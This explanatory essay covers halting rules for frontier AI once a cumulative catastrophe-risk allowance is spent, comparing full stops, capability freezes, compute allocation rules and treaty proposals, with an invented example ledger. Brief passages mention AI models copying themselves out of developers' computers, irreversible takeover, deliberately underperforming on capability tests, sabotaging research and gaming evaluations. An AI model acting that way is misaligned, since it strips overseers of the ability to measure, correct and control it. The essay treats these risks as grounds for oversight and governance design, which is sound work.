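# Halting Rules for Frontier AI When a Cumulative Risk Allowance Runs Out

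## What a cumulative risk allowance is and what it means to use it up

A cumulative risk allowance is a fixed total probability of catastrophe that a society or a single developer agrees to accept over a stated period while building advanced AI. It covers irreversible disasters from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), such as human extinction or permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Each new generation of models uses up part of the allowance, as does each month that people use existing models. The allowance is used up when the estimated risk already taken equals the agreed total. A halting rule, set in advance, then determines what must stop and what may continue.

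Limits on dangerous technologies are usually rates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. American aviation rules limit the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A plant that meets its limit this year may operate next year on the same terms. A cumulative allowance, by contrast, runs out, so somebody has to decide beforehand what happens when it does.

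### Hazard and cumulative hazard

Probabilities are awkward to keep accounts in, because they do not add. Two 50 percent risks in a row make a 75 percent risk, not a certainty. Hazard does add. The hazard is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet, and cumulative hazard, written H, is hazard added up over time. A total of H gives a catastrophe probability of

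1 − e^(−H)

where e is the constant 2.718. Going the other way, a probability P corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − P).

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economist's formal model of proposals to slow AI development, Gan (2026) gives an example in which a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which is a probability of about 11 percent. The two figures are nearly equal when small (a probability of 5 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.0513) but diverge as they grow (75 percent corresponds to 1.386). Hazards from several developers also add, so three companies that share an allowance of 0.0513 equally get 0.0171 each, or about 1.7 percent.

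An early proposal shows what goes wrong without this conversion. *Risk contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong from about 2016, suggested that people trade permits to endanger the world much as firms trade permits to emit carbon dioxide. A critic replied with the example of Russian roulette. If a player pulls the trigger seven times, spinning the six chambers before each pull, the probabilities add up to seven sixths of a life, more than the one life at stake. The actual chance of death over the seven pulls is 72 percent. The price of a permit should not depend on whether one counts the pulls separately or together, and measuring risk in units of hazard avoids this problem. Each pull has a hazard of 0.182, seven pulls total 1.276, and the formula converts 1.276 back into 72 percent. The post's author answered that the discrepancy is negligible for small probabilities, which is fair at 5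 percent but wrong at the much larger totals that some people now discuss for AI.

The critic's other, deeper objection was that the budget should refill when no harm results. Someone who drives to the cinema on Friday takes a small risk of dying, but if they are home unharmed on Saturday, they have lost nothing. The reply was that this part of the budget stays used up, because the risk consists of the share of possible futures that the drive put at stake, and a lucky outcome does not change that share.

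Under a cumulative allowance, risk that has been taken and survived counts as used up. Otherwise the allowance could never run out, since anyone still alive to check it would find all of it remaining. A 5 percent total would permit a 5 percent risk again and again, and fourteen such risks together give a more than even chance of catastrophe.

The convention's drawback is that the total does not measure present danger. Five percent is the chance as seen from the start of the period, and people who have come through most of it unharmed face only the risk that remains. The critic is also right that past risk alone is no reason to refuse a next step that is worth its own risk. An allowance makes sense as a limit on a whole course of action, chosen at the outset by people who don't trust a long series of separately reasonable decisions to add up to something they would have accepted.

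### State risk and step risk

AI development uses up a risk allowance through two kinds of risk, and a halt affects them differently. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). State risk comes from being in a situation and grows with the time spent there. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk comes from moving into a new situation and generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes.

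For AI, state risk builds up each month that a model of a given capability exists or is in use. A deployed model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions the longer it runs. Step risk comes from training a more capable model or using it for the first time, when nobody yet knows its properties.

Gan combines state risk and step risk in one sum over levels of capability. The state part multiplies the monthly hazard at each level by the months spent there. The step part adds up the hazard of each advance and does not depend on time. Going slower with nothing else changed therefore increases the total, because step risk stays the same while state risk builds up over more months. A pause adds no step risk, but state risk keeps accruing. Delay reduces total risk only if people use the time to make models safer. In Gan's model, safety research scales down both kinds of hazard by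 the same factor, so a month of waiting can remove more risk than it adds.

Nobody has measured how the danger from real systems divides between the two kinds of risk. Gan assumes an even split. The split matters for halting rules because a ban on new training runs addresses only step risk.

### Who has proposed such limits

The proposal closest to a true lifetime total predates the current debate about AI and covers existential risk from every source. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argued for "a strict risk budget over our entire future". *What is existential security*, an essay that collects his remarks on the subject, reproduces the arithmetic. If humanity held existential risk at 1 percent per century, it would last another 100 centuries on average. If it instead started at 1 percent and cut the risk by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering an existential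 catastrophe would exceed 90 percent. In the terms used above, the hazards would sum to only about 0.10 over all future centuries. A finite allowance can therefore last forever, provided that the risk in each century keeps falling.

*Risk contracts* had also aimed at a fixed total. As an example, it proposed an initial budget of 10^(−15) for each human alive in 2016, or roughly seven in a million for the whole population. It also considered AI systems that build their own successors. If each generation passes on a fixed fraction of its budget, and each extra unit of safety work halves the risk, then the work needed grows by a constant amount per generation, and the total work grows with the square of the number of generations.

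*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats a developer's risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed, as a budget that it "spends" as it builds models. The developer divides this budget among capabilities. One that wants to improve its models' coding might assign a larger share to the cyberattacks that better coding makes possible. Experts then work out the test scores at which a model needs stronger safeguards to keep the risk within its share. In one fictional example, a model that scores 60 percent on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, requires a certain level of security to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent per year. A developer that cannot reach the required level of protection must put development on hold.

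That example sets its limit "per year", so it is not a cumulative allowance. Campos and colleagues prefer to state a tolerance per unit of time, which gives the developer a new budget each year. Another of their examples allows a 10 percent chance per year that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. A developer that used the full allowance every year for ten years would have run a 65 percent risk over the decade without ever exceeding its limit. The hold on development is also triggered by missing safeguards, regardless of how much risk the developer ran in earlier years.

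The most specific number comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). The group, which forecasts AI development, described several ways the US government could slow it down. It considers a cap on risk the best option in principle, but hard to carry out well. Each company would have to stay below a limit such as 1 percent existential risk per month, as estimated by outside assessors.

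The figure comes from a worked example in which hypothetical assessors believe that AI, at full speed, would take 1.5 years to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at nearly all cognitive work. They put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that period at 75 percent. The group suggests that with the risk cap in place, the chance might fall to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three frontier companies, this "would mean an average risk incurred of roughly 1% per month".

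The post does not show the division, but it can be reconstructed. A probability of 40 percent is a cumulative hazard of 0.511. Shared among three companies, that is 0.170 each, and spread over 18 months it is 0.0095 a month, or just under 1 percent. The weak point is the 18 months, which is how long the transition takes at full speed, even though the cap is meant to slow it down. The post estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. If the American companies used that year, the same 0.511 would have to cover 30 months, and each company's average would drop to 0.57 percent a month.

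The post never states how many months it used. The footnote to the figure is about a different problem, when a takeover counts as irreversible. A late marker, such as a billion deaths, may come well after governments have lost the power to intervene. An early one, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own datacenter, is more useful but vaguer and harder to agree on. Any allowance needs to specify which marker it uses, because a 5 percent limit means something different for each.

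The AI Futures Project notes that the early stages would probably carry less risk than the later ones, so the monthly cap would have to be higher than the average. Gan reworks the same example and finds that a cap that uses up exactly one extra year comes to about 1.6 percent per company per month. All of these figures depend on the group's estimate of 75 percent, which many forecasters would put far lower.

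A monthly cap does little to limit total risk. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month would together reach 42 percent after 18 months, 59 percent after 30 months and 83 percent after five years, without ever exceeding the cap. The cumulative allowance in the example is 40 percent. A rule based on it would fix the total at 0.511 and let the monthly risk vary.

"Risk budget" has yet another meaning in engineering work. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, use it for limits on the risk that a deployed system's data, hardware and model may each contribute at any moment. This kind of budget can't be used up, because it doesn't add up risk over time.

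### Whether anyone has adopted one

No company or government is known to have adopted a cumulative risk allowance for AI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an independent evaluator, lists twelve developers with published policies on severe risks. According to a review by Ziosi and colleagues from April 2026, developers most often decide what is acceptable by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger particular safeguards. These thresholds use a model's abilities as a stand-in for risk and assign no probability to the harm. Some company policies do contain numbers, but these can measure something other than the probability of harm. For example, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares such policies, recorded two thresholds at Elon Musk's company xAI. Its models should answer fewer than one in 20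 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and should be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These are test scores and can't be added to a running total of catastrophe risk.

Current practice may even work against keeping such a total. Ziosi and colleagues observe that many developers now assess marginal risk, which is the change in risk from a new model relative to a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. Each release can then look like a small change while the absolute level of risk rises unnoticed. They list the accumulation of risk across the industry among the field's unsolved problems. A company could keep a cumulative total privately, which a review of published practice would miss.

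### An example ledger

No real ledger exists, so the figures below are invented for illustration and are not estimates. They describe an allowance of 5 percent that is nearly used up.

| Entry (invented figures) | Cumulative hazard |
|---|---|
| Allowance, equal to a 5 percent probability | 0.0513 |
| Spent so far | 0.0480 |
| Remaining | 0.0033 |
| Added by models in use, per month | 0.0003 |
| Added by training and first using the next generation | 0.0060 |

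The next training run would exceed the allowance. It would add 0.006 when only 0.0033 remains, bringing the total to 0.054, a probability of 5.3 percent, not counting what the new models would add each month in use. The overrun is about a quarter of a percentage point, which may seem to a developer a poor reason to cancel a generation of models. To stay within the allowance today, the developer would have to make the run 45 percent less hazardous, and the run would then use up the rest of the allowance.

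Waiting does not help by itself. If all training stopped today, the developer's step risk would end, but the state risk from models already in use would continue at the same rate and use up the allowance in 11 months. After six months of delay, the remaining allowance would be 0.0015, and the run's risk would have to fall by 75 percent to fit within it.

None of this would breach a monthly cap. Even if a single company were responsible for every entry in the ledger, and trained and released the next generation within one month, it would add 0.0063 that month, which is below the 1 percent cap that the AI Futures Project offers as an example.

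There are five competing proposals for what should happen when the allowance runs out. A full stop would end frontier training and withdraw the models that carry the risk. A capability freeze would prohibit building any model more capable than today's, but existing models would stay in use, so the risk of 0.0003 a month would continue. A third approach would permit only net-risk-reducing activity, meaning AI work expected to remove more catastrophic risk than it adds. Earn-back credit would restore part of the allowance to a developer that demonstrates a gain in safety. Opponents of any automatic halt would treat exhaustion as a warning and leave the next step to judgment at the time.

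## The case for a full stop

Supporters of a full stop argue that if 5 percent was the most catastrophe risk anyone could justify, any risk beyond it is unjustified by definition, however small the next step looks. In the example ledger, the next generation of models would exceed the allowance by a quarter of a percentage point, and on this argument even that is too much. A government that overspends can repay the debt later, but nobody can correct an overrun that ends in extinction.

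The argument from definition works if whoever set the total had already weighed the benefits of AI and the dangers of stopping, and would still choose the same figure. If they picked 5 percent because it was a round number, the argument is weak, though the point about irreversibility still holds.

The most detailed proposals for stopping come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that AI on its current course will probably cause human extinction. They don't use a cumulative allowance, but in effect they think the next steps in AI would exceed any allowance a reasonable society would set. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent. Other industries, such as nuclear power,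 take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The MIRI researchers also argue for stopping early, at a limit well below the danger level, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe in ordinary use, governments would have to police use as well as training, which is far more invasive.

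### The off switch

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, distinguish the ability to halt from the decision to do so. Their "off switch" is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let a legitimate authority, such as the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, stop all dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, for decades if necessary. Using it produces a "halt". They mainly ask governments to build the switch now, since people who disagree about whether to halt can still agree that humanity should be able to.

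They divide a halt into three stages. The first deals with any emergency, such as a model that has copied itself out of its developer's computers. The second is a pause of months to years, during which governments build the machinery for the third, a moratorium that might last decades. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version from 2026, suggests that an AI disaster might prompt governments to use the switch, but warns that they may get no such signal before the catastrophe itself. A cumulative allowance would provide a trigger that doesn't depend on a disaster.

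The switch for halting AI development does not exist, and Barnett and Scher acknowledge that little of it has been designed. Their open questions include what the simplest workable version would be, and whether an American president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. A risk allowance can run out whether or not the switch exists, so the switch has to be built before then.

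### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues have drafted a fifteen-article treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from building superintelligence. They describe superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty's central limits are on training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be banned. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

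The upper limit on training computation is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, used about three times as much. The MIRI researchers would rather limit what models can do, but they limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

Anyone whose chips have more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to house them in declared facilities within 120 days. The 16-chip threshold follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, while a data centre with 100,000 of them reaches 10^24 in under three hours. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Inspectors would monitor the sites with cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun declared workloads to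 check them. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onward.

The draft's most contentious part is a ban on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below a single chip within three years to give the same protection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also argues that if governments control only computation, progress continues through data and algorithms. The draft would therefore ban or supervise work on more efficient general-purpose training, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Research on applications such as drug discovery could continue.

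To enforce the ban, states would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is conceivable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research. They concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice.

### What a full stop has to cover

The draft agreement is severe, but it leaves existing models running, so it isn't a full stop in the sense used here. The table compares the two.

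| Activity | How it adds risk | Draft agreement | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) | Step risk from a new model | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Ban at the frontier |
| Post-training (further training of an existing model) | Step risk, since it can add dangerous abilities | Ban above 10^23 FLOP | Ban for models that carry the risk |
| Internal use by the developer | State risk, and faster work on successors | No general ban; monitoring of large chip clusters | Ban for models that carry the risk |
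| Public use | State risk | No general ban; monitoring of large chip clusters | Ban for models that carry the risk |
| Research on algorithms | Makes later training cheaper and easier to hide | Ban or supervision | Ban |

Scher and colleagues tolerate existing models because, as of August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. By their own reasoning, that tolerance should end once a model can substantially automate AI research. An exhausted allowance is a stricter test, because any model that adds to the total risk must be withdrawn, even if it is no more dangerous than it was last year.

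Internal use is the easiest item to overlook. A company could withdraw a model from its customers but keep using thousands of copies internally to design its next model. It would then comply with a ban on public release while still using up the risk allowance.

### The example ledger after a full stop

Unlike a ban on training alone, a full stop today that applied to every copy would cut the ledger's monthly hazard from 0.0003 to zero and preserve the remaining risk allowance of 0.0033 indefinitely.

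In practice, a full stop would miss some copies of AI models. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters a model runs on, so anyone can download and run them. Thieves may have other copies. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using openly released weights, and aim only to prevent large-scale retraining of those models.

Suppose, for illustration, that copies of released weights account for a fifth of the ledger's monthly hazard. After the stop, they would still add 0.00006 a month and use up the remaining 0.0033 in 55 months. Over a ten-year halt they would add 0.0072, more than the 0.0060 from the training run that the stop prevented. If the halt began only when the allowance reached zero, the copies would exceed it from the first month. Releasing weights therefore commits part of the allowance in advance, for as long as the copies stay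 dangerous. A strict rule would have to count that future hazard against the allowance on the day of release, or require the stop early enough to leave room for it.

The leftover hazard might also shrink. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion to the paper on risk ceilings, assumes that safety research during a pause cuts the hazard from existing models by about 64 percent a year. At that rate the copies would add only about 0.0007 in total, however long the halt lasted. The assumption suits models that their developer still controls, but better safety training doesn't reach copies on other people's computers. Only outside defences, such as stronger computer security or screening for engineered pathogens, would reduce the risk from those copies.

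### Lost benefits and uneven compliance

Scher and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks of their plan. The world would forgo better models, industry and financial markets would suffer, the United States would give up its lead, and governments would gain surveillance powers that they could abuse. On lost benefits, they reply that people could keep using today's AI and that self-driving cars, medical tools and similar projects could get exemptions. This is a fair defence of the draft agreement but a weaker defence of a full stop, which would also withdraw the most useful models. Supporters of a full stop therefore have to rely on the size of the risk. If the chance of extinction is 10 percent, the losses from waiting look small by comparison, although people who die before a delayed cure arrives would never benefit from it. The case for a full stop is much weaker if the chance is 0.1 percent.

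A halt that binds only cautious developers also lets the others take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. In Gan's more optimistic model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The follower takes that long because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has fewer of these left to learn as the gap closes.

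MIRI proposes a worldwide treaty with inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI facilities that violate it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that enforcement gets harder if dangerous capabilities come to need less computation, because more actors can then break the agreement. The whole treaty therefore depends on its research ban, which would be the hardest part for inspectors to verify.

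### Catching up after a halt

A halt on training does not by itself stop factories from making chips or researchers from having ideas, and developers can use all the accumulated chips and ideas when it ends. Gan assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months whether or not a developer is training, so it grows sixteenfold during a two-year halt. Gan also assumes that quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research, so the developer restarts at four times its old pace. In Gan's model, a two-year halt just before the transition from automated coding to AI that beats top human experts would shorten that transition from 18 months to about six and a half. If algorithms also kept improving threefold a year, each unit of computation would accomplish nine times as much by the end of the halt.

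In this model, a halt still lowers the chance of catastrophe, from 75 percent to roughly 30 percent if safety research continues at its ordinary pace. But two assumptions favour that result. First, the model assumes that step risk depends only on how much capability a developer gains, so a sudden jump is no worse than a slow climb to the same level. People who worry about rapid catch-up think the speed is itself dangerous, because developers have less time to notice a problem before they reach the next level. Second, the model assumes that safety researchers learn as fast during the halt as before it. If a full stop shuts down the frontier models they study, they will probably learn more slowly, and the halt will reduce the risk by less.

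A halt also weakens over time as stocks of chips grow. Gan calculates that a rival who secretly broke the agreement at the start would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier, but one who broke it two years later would need only 5.7 months, leaving the other side less time to respond. In the paper's main example, voluntary cooperation stops being sustainable after about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

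The draft agreement would slow both kinds of build-up. Its research bans cover algorithms and chip design, and the coalition's council could limit annual chip production. Scher and colleagues also considered dismantling existing chips and the supply chain, which a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of current AI. That reason is weaker under a full stop, because many of the chips would be idle anyway.

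### How a halt would end

Barnett and Scher would lift a halt once humanity has "justified confidence" that developing advanced AI won't cause a catastrophe. They expect this to take years or decades and think the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for getting there. Scher and colleagues suggest more concrete possible conditions, though they leave the details open. These include a years-long record of success in alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. In the 2026 conference version, they cite a public statement with tens of thousands of signatures calling for broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan describes it, instead uses set dates, with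 the United States and China pausing in 2035 and restarting in 2040.

Past treaties offer little guidance on when to lift a limit on AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most of their exit clauses deal with a state that wants to leave early. Finke then graded possible conditions for relaxing a limit on AI. A fixed date is easy to verify but a poor guide to whether the risk has fallen, and developers who expect the limit to lapse can use the time to prepare to race. Progress in safety tracks the risk better, but it is harder to verify and has little precedent.

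A restart condition of that kind might require a capable model that withstands every attempt to make it produce harmful output. In one exercise that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours without finding a way to defeat a model's safeguards on all ten test cases. In an open challenge, several people managed it within five days, so a halt with that condition would have continued.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would draft the restart conditions. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. MIRI's draft has no end date, and its council could make lasting increases to the training limits only if both the United States and China consented. Deadlock would therefore tend to end Finke's halt and prolong MIRI's. This difference probably matters more than the wording of the conditions. Finke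 expects opinions on AI risk to converge as the dangers become clearer, but a treaty has to work even if opinions remain divided.

Under a cumulative allowance, unlike under these proposals, no amount of safety progress makes room for another training run once the total is gone. Even if researchers cut the hazard of the ledger's next generation from 0.0060 to 0.0001, it would still exceed a remainder of zero. A full stop at exhaustion is therefore permanent unless somebody grants a new allowance, and whoever grants it must explain why the old total was not the most risk they could justify. Stopping earlier avoids this problem. If 0.0033 remains, training can restart only if the combined hazard from the next training run, use of the new model and any leftover copies of old models would stay below that amount.

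## Freezing capabilities at their current level

A capability freeze would stop the step risk of building more capable models, but state risk would continue because people would keep using today's models. In the example ledger, the freeze would cancel the training run that adds 0.0060, but models in use would still add 0.0003 a month.

The main advantage of a freeze over a full stop is that people keep the services they rely on. *The Closing Window* argues that governments restraining AI should ideally let people keep running existing models, because this lowers the economic cost and political resistance. A July 2026 column in Semafor argued that current models could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped immediately, provided companies built more data centres.

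A freeze is also easier to enforce than a ban on using existing models. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Inspectors enforcing a freeze can therefore concentrate on large data centres and don't have to find small clusters. This advantage disappears once existing models are themselves dangerous. *The Closing Window* treats a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to build a catastrophic successor.

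### Three ways to hold developers back

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 post lists four options for the US government, the last of which is the monthly risk cap. The other three restrict how companies use their computing power or their models, and only the first, a pause, is a true freeze. The group regards the pause as a stopgap until the government moves to either minimum allocations of computing power or an age limit on the models companies use for research.

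During the pause, companies could use their computing power only for inference (running existing models) for outside customers, and would have to leave any spare chips idle. Customers might not be able to use that much capacity. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a filing in which Anthropic reported that demand for computing power had historically exceeded supply, but warned that it could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

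Auditors with the access of a trusted employee would confirm that the work was for outsiders. Interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh. A company could still get around the pause by generating and stockpiling training data beforehand, or by having a friendly outside firm use its models to produce training data and send it back. The AI Futures Project would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Staff could still find ways to make existing models cheaper to run, and the group accepts this gap in the pause.

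The second option would require a company to use at least 70 percent of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for improving capabilities. This would be a drastic change. According to Gan, at least 73 percent of the compute spending in one frontier company's 2026 accounts was for uses other than serving paying customers.

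Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the group would rely on requiring companies to publish their safety research. A company that used its safety share to improve capabilities would then pay the full cost and hand the results to its competitors. But companies may keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the experiments less relevant. The group suggests exempting code that would reveal a model's design, and starting with a safety floor of about 5 percent of computing power, then raising it once the system works. Even so, it assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities about as much as spending another 5 percent of computing power on them directly.

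The government would also track progress with a combined measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and adjust the floors in response. Companies might train their models to underperform on these tests. Auditors could train a model further on the tested tasks to check for hidden ability, and search the company's research records for signs of deliberate underperformance.

The third option is a nine-month lag. Companies could use a model to help with AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This weakens the feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next, and delays when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. Auditors would have to examine what models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. Companies could evade the rule because code for a product can look much like code for an experiment.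 Exemptions for safety research and monitoring would add loopholes. The lag also would not stop people from training a more capable model with older AI assistants, so step risk continues.

### What counts as a capability gain

The simplest freeze would ban new pretraining runs, but a model's capabilities can grow without a new run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a company as a frontier developer if it significantly extends an existing model's capabilities through further training or major new features such as tool use.

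Scaffolding, the instructions and software around a model, can greatly improve its performance. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI systems built scaffolding for other models without retraining them. GPT-5.4-mini's average score rose from 0.488 to 0.750, almost level with the 0.761 that the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash achieved unaided, and Gemini-3.5-flash's own score rose to 0.871. According to the paper, scaffolding mostly brings out abilities that a model already has but uses unreliably. A nine-month-old model with new scaffolding might therefore be nearly as useful for AI research as its successor, which would undermine the lag.

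The gains from scaffolding seem to shrink as models improve. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that elaborate search procedures helped weaker models with machine-learning engineering, while stronger models did at least as well with a plain setup. It suggests that post-training now teaches models to do what scaffolding used to do for them. If so, a freeze that banned new scaffolding but allowed post-training would achieve little.

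Cheaper inference is harder to classify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that improvements made after training go further with reasoning models, because developers can often raise performance by letting a model use more computing power. If the cost of running a model halves, the same money buys twice as much reasoning or twice as many copies.

A broad definition of a capability freeze would cover the performance of the whole system, including both the models and the tools used with them. Evaluators would record the best results anyone can get from existing models on tests of dangerous abilities, using the best available tools and a fixed budget. Any improvement on those results would count as a capability gain.

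| Change | Why it matters | Treatment under a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Can add abilities to an existing model | Ban, except for safety training that passes a retest |
| Tools and scaffolding | Get better results from an unchanged model | Retest after every major addition |
| Cheaper inference | Buys more reasoning or more copies for the same money | Limit computing power per task if results improve |
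| Stored training data | Adds nothing during the freeze but speeds up the next training run | Ban stockpiling and inspect data before any restart |

This definition would catch many ordinary product improvements, and it would be hard to apply. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes testing models for unexplained gains, which would suggest that somebody had broken the rules. But abilities are hard to predict, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a surprising score can justify an investigation but cannot prove a violation.

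Monitoring chips has similar limits. Power use and memory traffic can help distinguish training from inference, but much of modern post-training consists of running a model and grading its answers, which looks like ordinary use. Governments could restrict chips to a list of approved models, although comparable controls on digital media have a poor record. Small experiments would go undetected, and about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide.

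### The example ledger during a freeze

During a freeze, models in use would still add hazard and would exceed the remaining allowance of 0.0033 after 11 months. After 20 months, they would have added as much hazard as the cancelled training run. Over five years, they would add 0.018 and bring the total to 0.066, which corresponds to a probability of 6.4 percent.

To stay within the allowance, developers have to make the existing models safer. Suppose safety work halves the hazard from these models every T months. The hazard t months from now is then 0.0003 × 2^(−t/T), and the total over all future months is

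0.0003 × T ÷ ln 2

where ln 2 is about 0.693. The total is finite even if the freeze never ends, because each period of T months adds half as much as the one before. It fits within 0.0033 only if the half-life T is under about 7.6 months, so the hazard must fall by about two-thirds a year.

That leaves little margin for error. If the safety work takes three months to have any effect, the longest acceptable half-life drops to 5.5 months. If 5 percent of today's hazard proves impossible to remove, that part alone adds 0.0018 to cumulative risk over ten years, more than half of the remaining allowance. If the freeze begins only when the allowance reaches zero, cumulative risk exceeds the allowance immediately, however good the safety work is.

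Nobody has measured the half-life for real AI systems, but Gan's model of AI development assumes rates of safety progress. Applying those rates to the ledger shows how much depends on how companies use their chips during the freeze. In the model, capability research gets 50 percent of computing power before the freeze, customers get 45 percent and safety research gets 5 percent. Half of normal safety progress in the model needs no dedicated chips, because companies also learn by studying the systems they have deployed.

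| Use of computing power during the freeze | Half-life of the hazard | Total future hazard | Effect on the remaining 0.0033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to customers | 16.1 months | 0.0070 | Exhausted after 15 months |
| Safety research keeps its 5 percent | 8.0 months | 0.0035 | Exhausted after 34 months |
| Safety research also gets the 50 percent from capability research | 3.7 months | 0.0016 | Never exhausted |

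On these assumptions, the AI Futures Project's pause fails because it takes away safety researchers' computing power. The group would like the pause to guarantee a minimum amount of computing power for safety research, but expects it to be hard to separate safety research from capability research.

The pause might do even worse than the table suggests. Gan assumes that state risk depends on how capable the models are, regardless of how much people use them. Raising customers' share of the chips from 45 to 100 percent would more than double customers' use of the models. If the hazard rose in proportion and safety did not improve, the remaining allowance would last only five months. This estimate probably overstates the problem, because some of the redirected chips were already running models inside the company, which carried its own risks.

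### Learning first and developing later

Gan also examines whether a freeze devoted to safety research could make later development acceptable. The model covers the transition from automated coding to AI that beats top human experts, and caps the hazard from the whole industry at 0.0492 a month. It also requires every stage of development to arrive within 12 months of when it would at full speed, so that a rival cannot take the lead.

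Without any progress in safety, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month just from being in use, which implies a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. This hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months in Gan's scenario, so the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. Developers have 30 months, counting the 18 that development takes at full speed and the 12 of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months would be too short. The productivity actually required is higher, because a company that devoted all its computing power to safety would never build the final model.

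Gan's proposed policy, "learn-then-replay", begins with a 12-month freeze, during which developers stop improving capabilities and put all their computing power into safety research. They then follow the development path they would have taken at full speed, one year late. By then they have four times as many chips, so the same path needs only 12.5 percent of their computing power. The other 87.5 percent goes to safety research until development finishes in month 30.

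A freeze keeps risk under the ceiling if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. At that minimum, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years.

Customers get nothing for the first 30 months, which is a serious problem for anyone who favours a freeze because it preserves services. The five-year loss looks small only because most of the value comes later, when many more chips are running much better models. A milder version has a 7.5-month learning period, then gives customers 38.9 percent of computing power. It reduces services by 4.1 percent over five years but by about half over the first two. It works only if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, and it also leaves a risk of 8 percent.

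A risk of 8 percent would exceed the ledger's entire 5 percent allowance. Learn-then-replay does better at the full assumed productivity, where the strict version leaves a risk of 2 percent. That risk could fit within a new allowance, but it exceeds the 0.33 percent left in the ledger.

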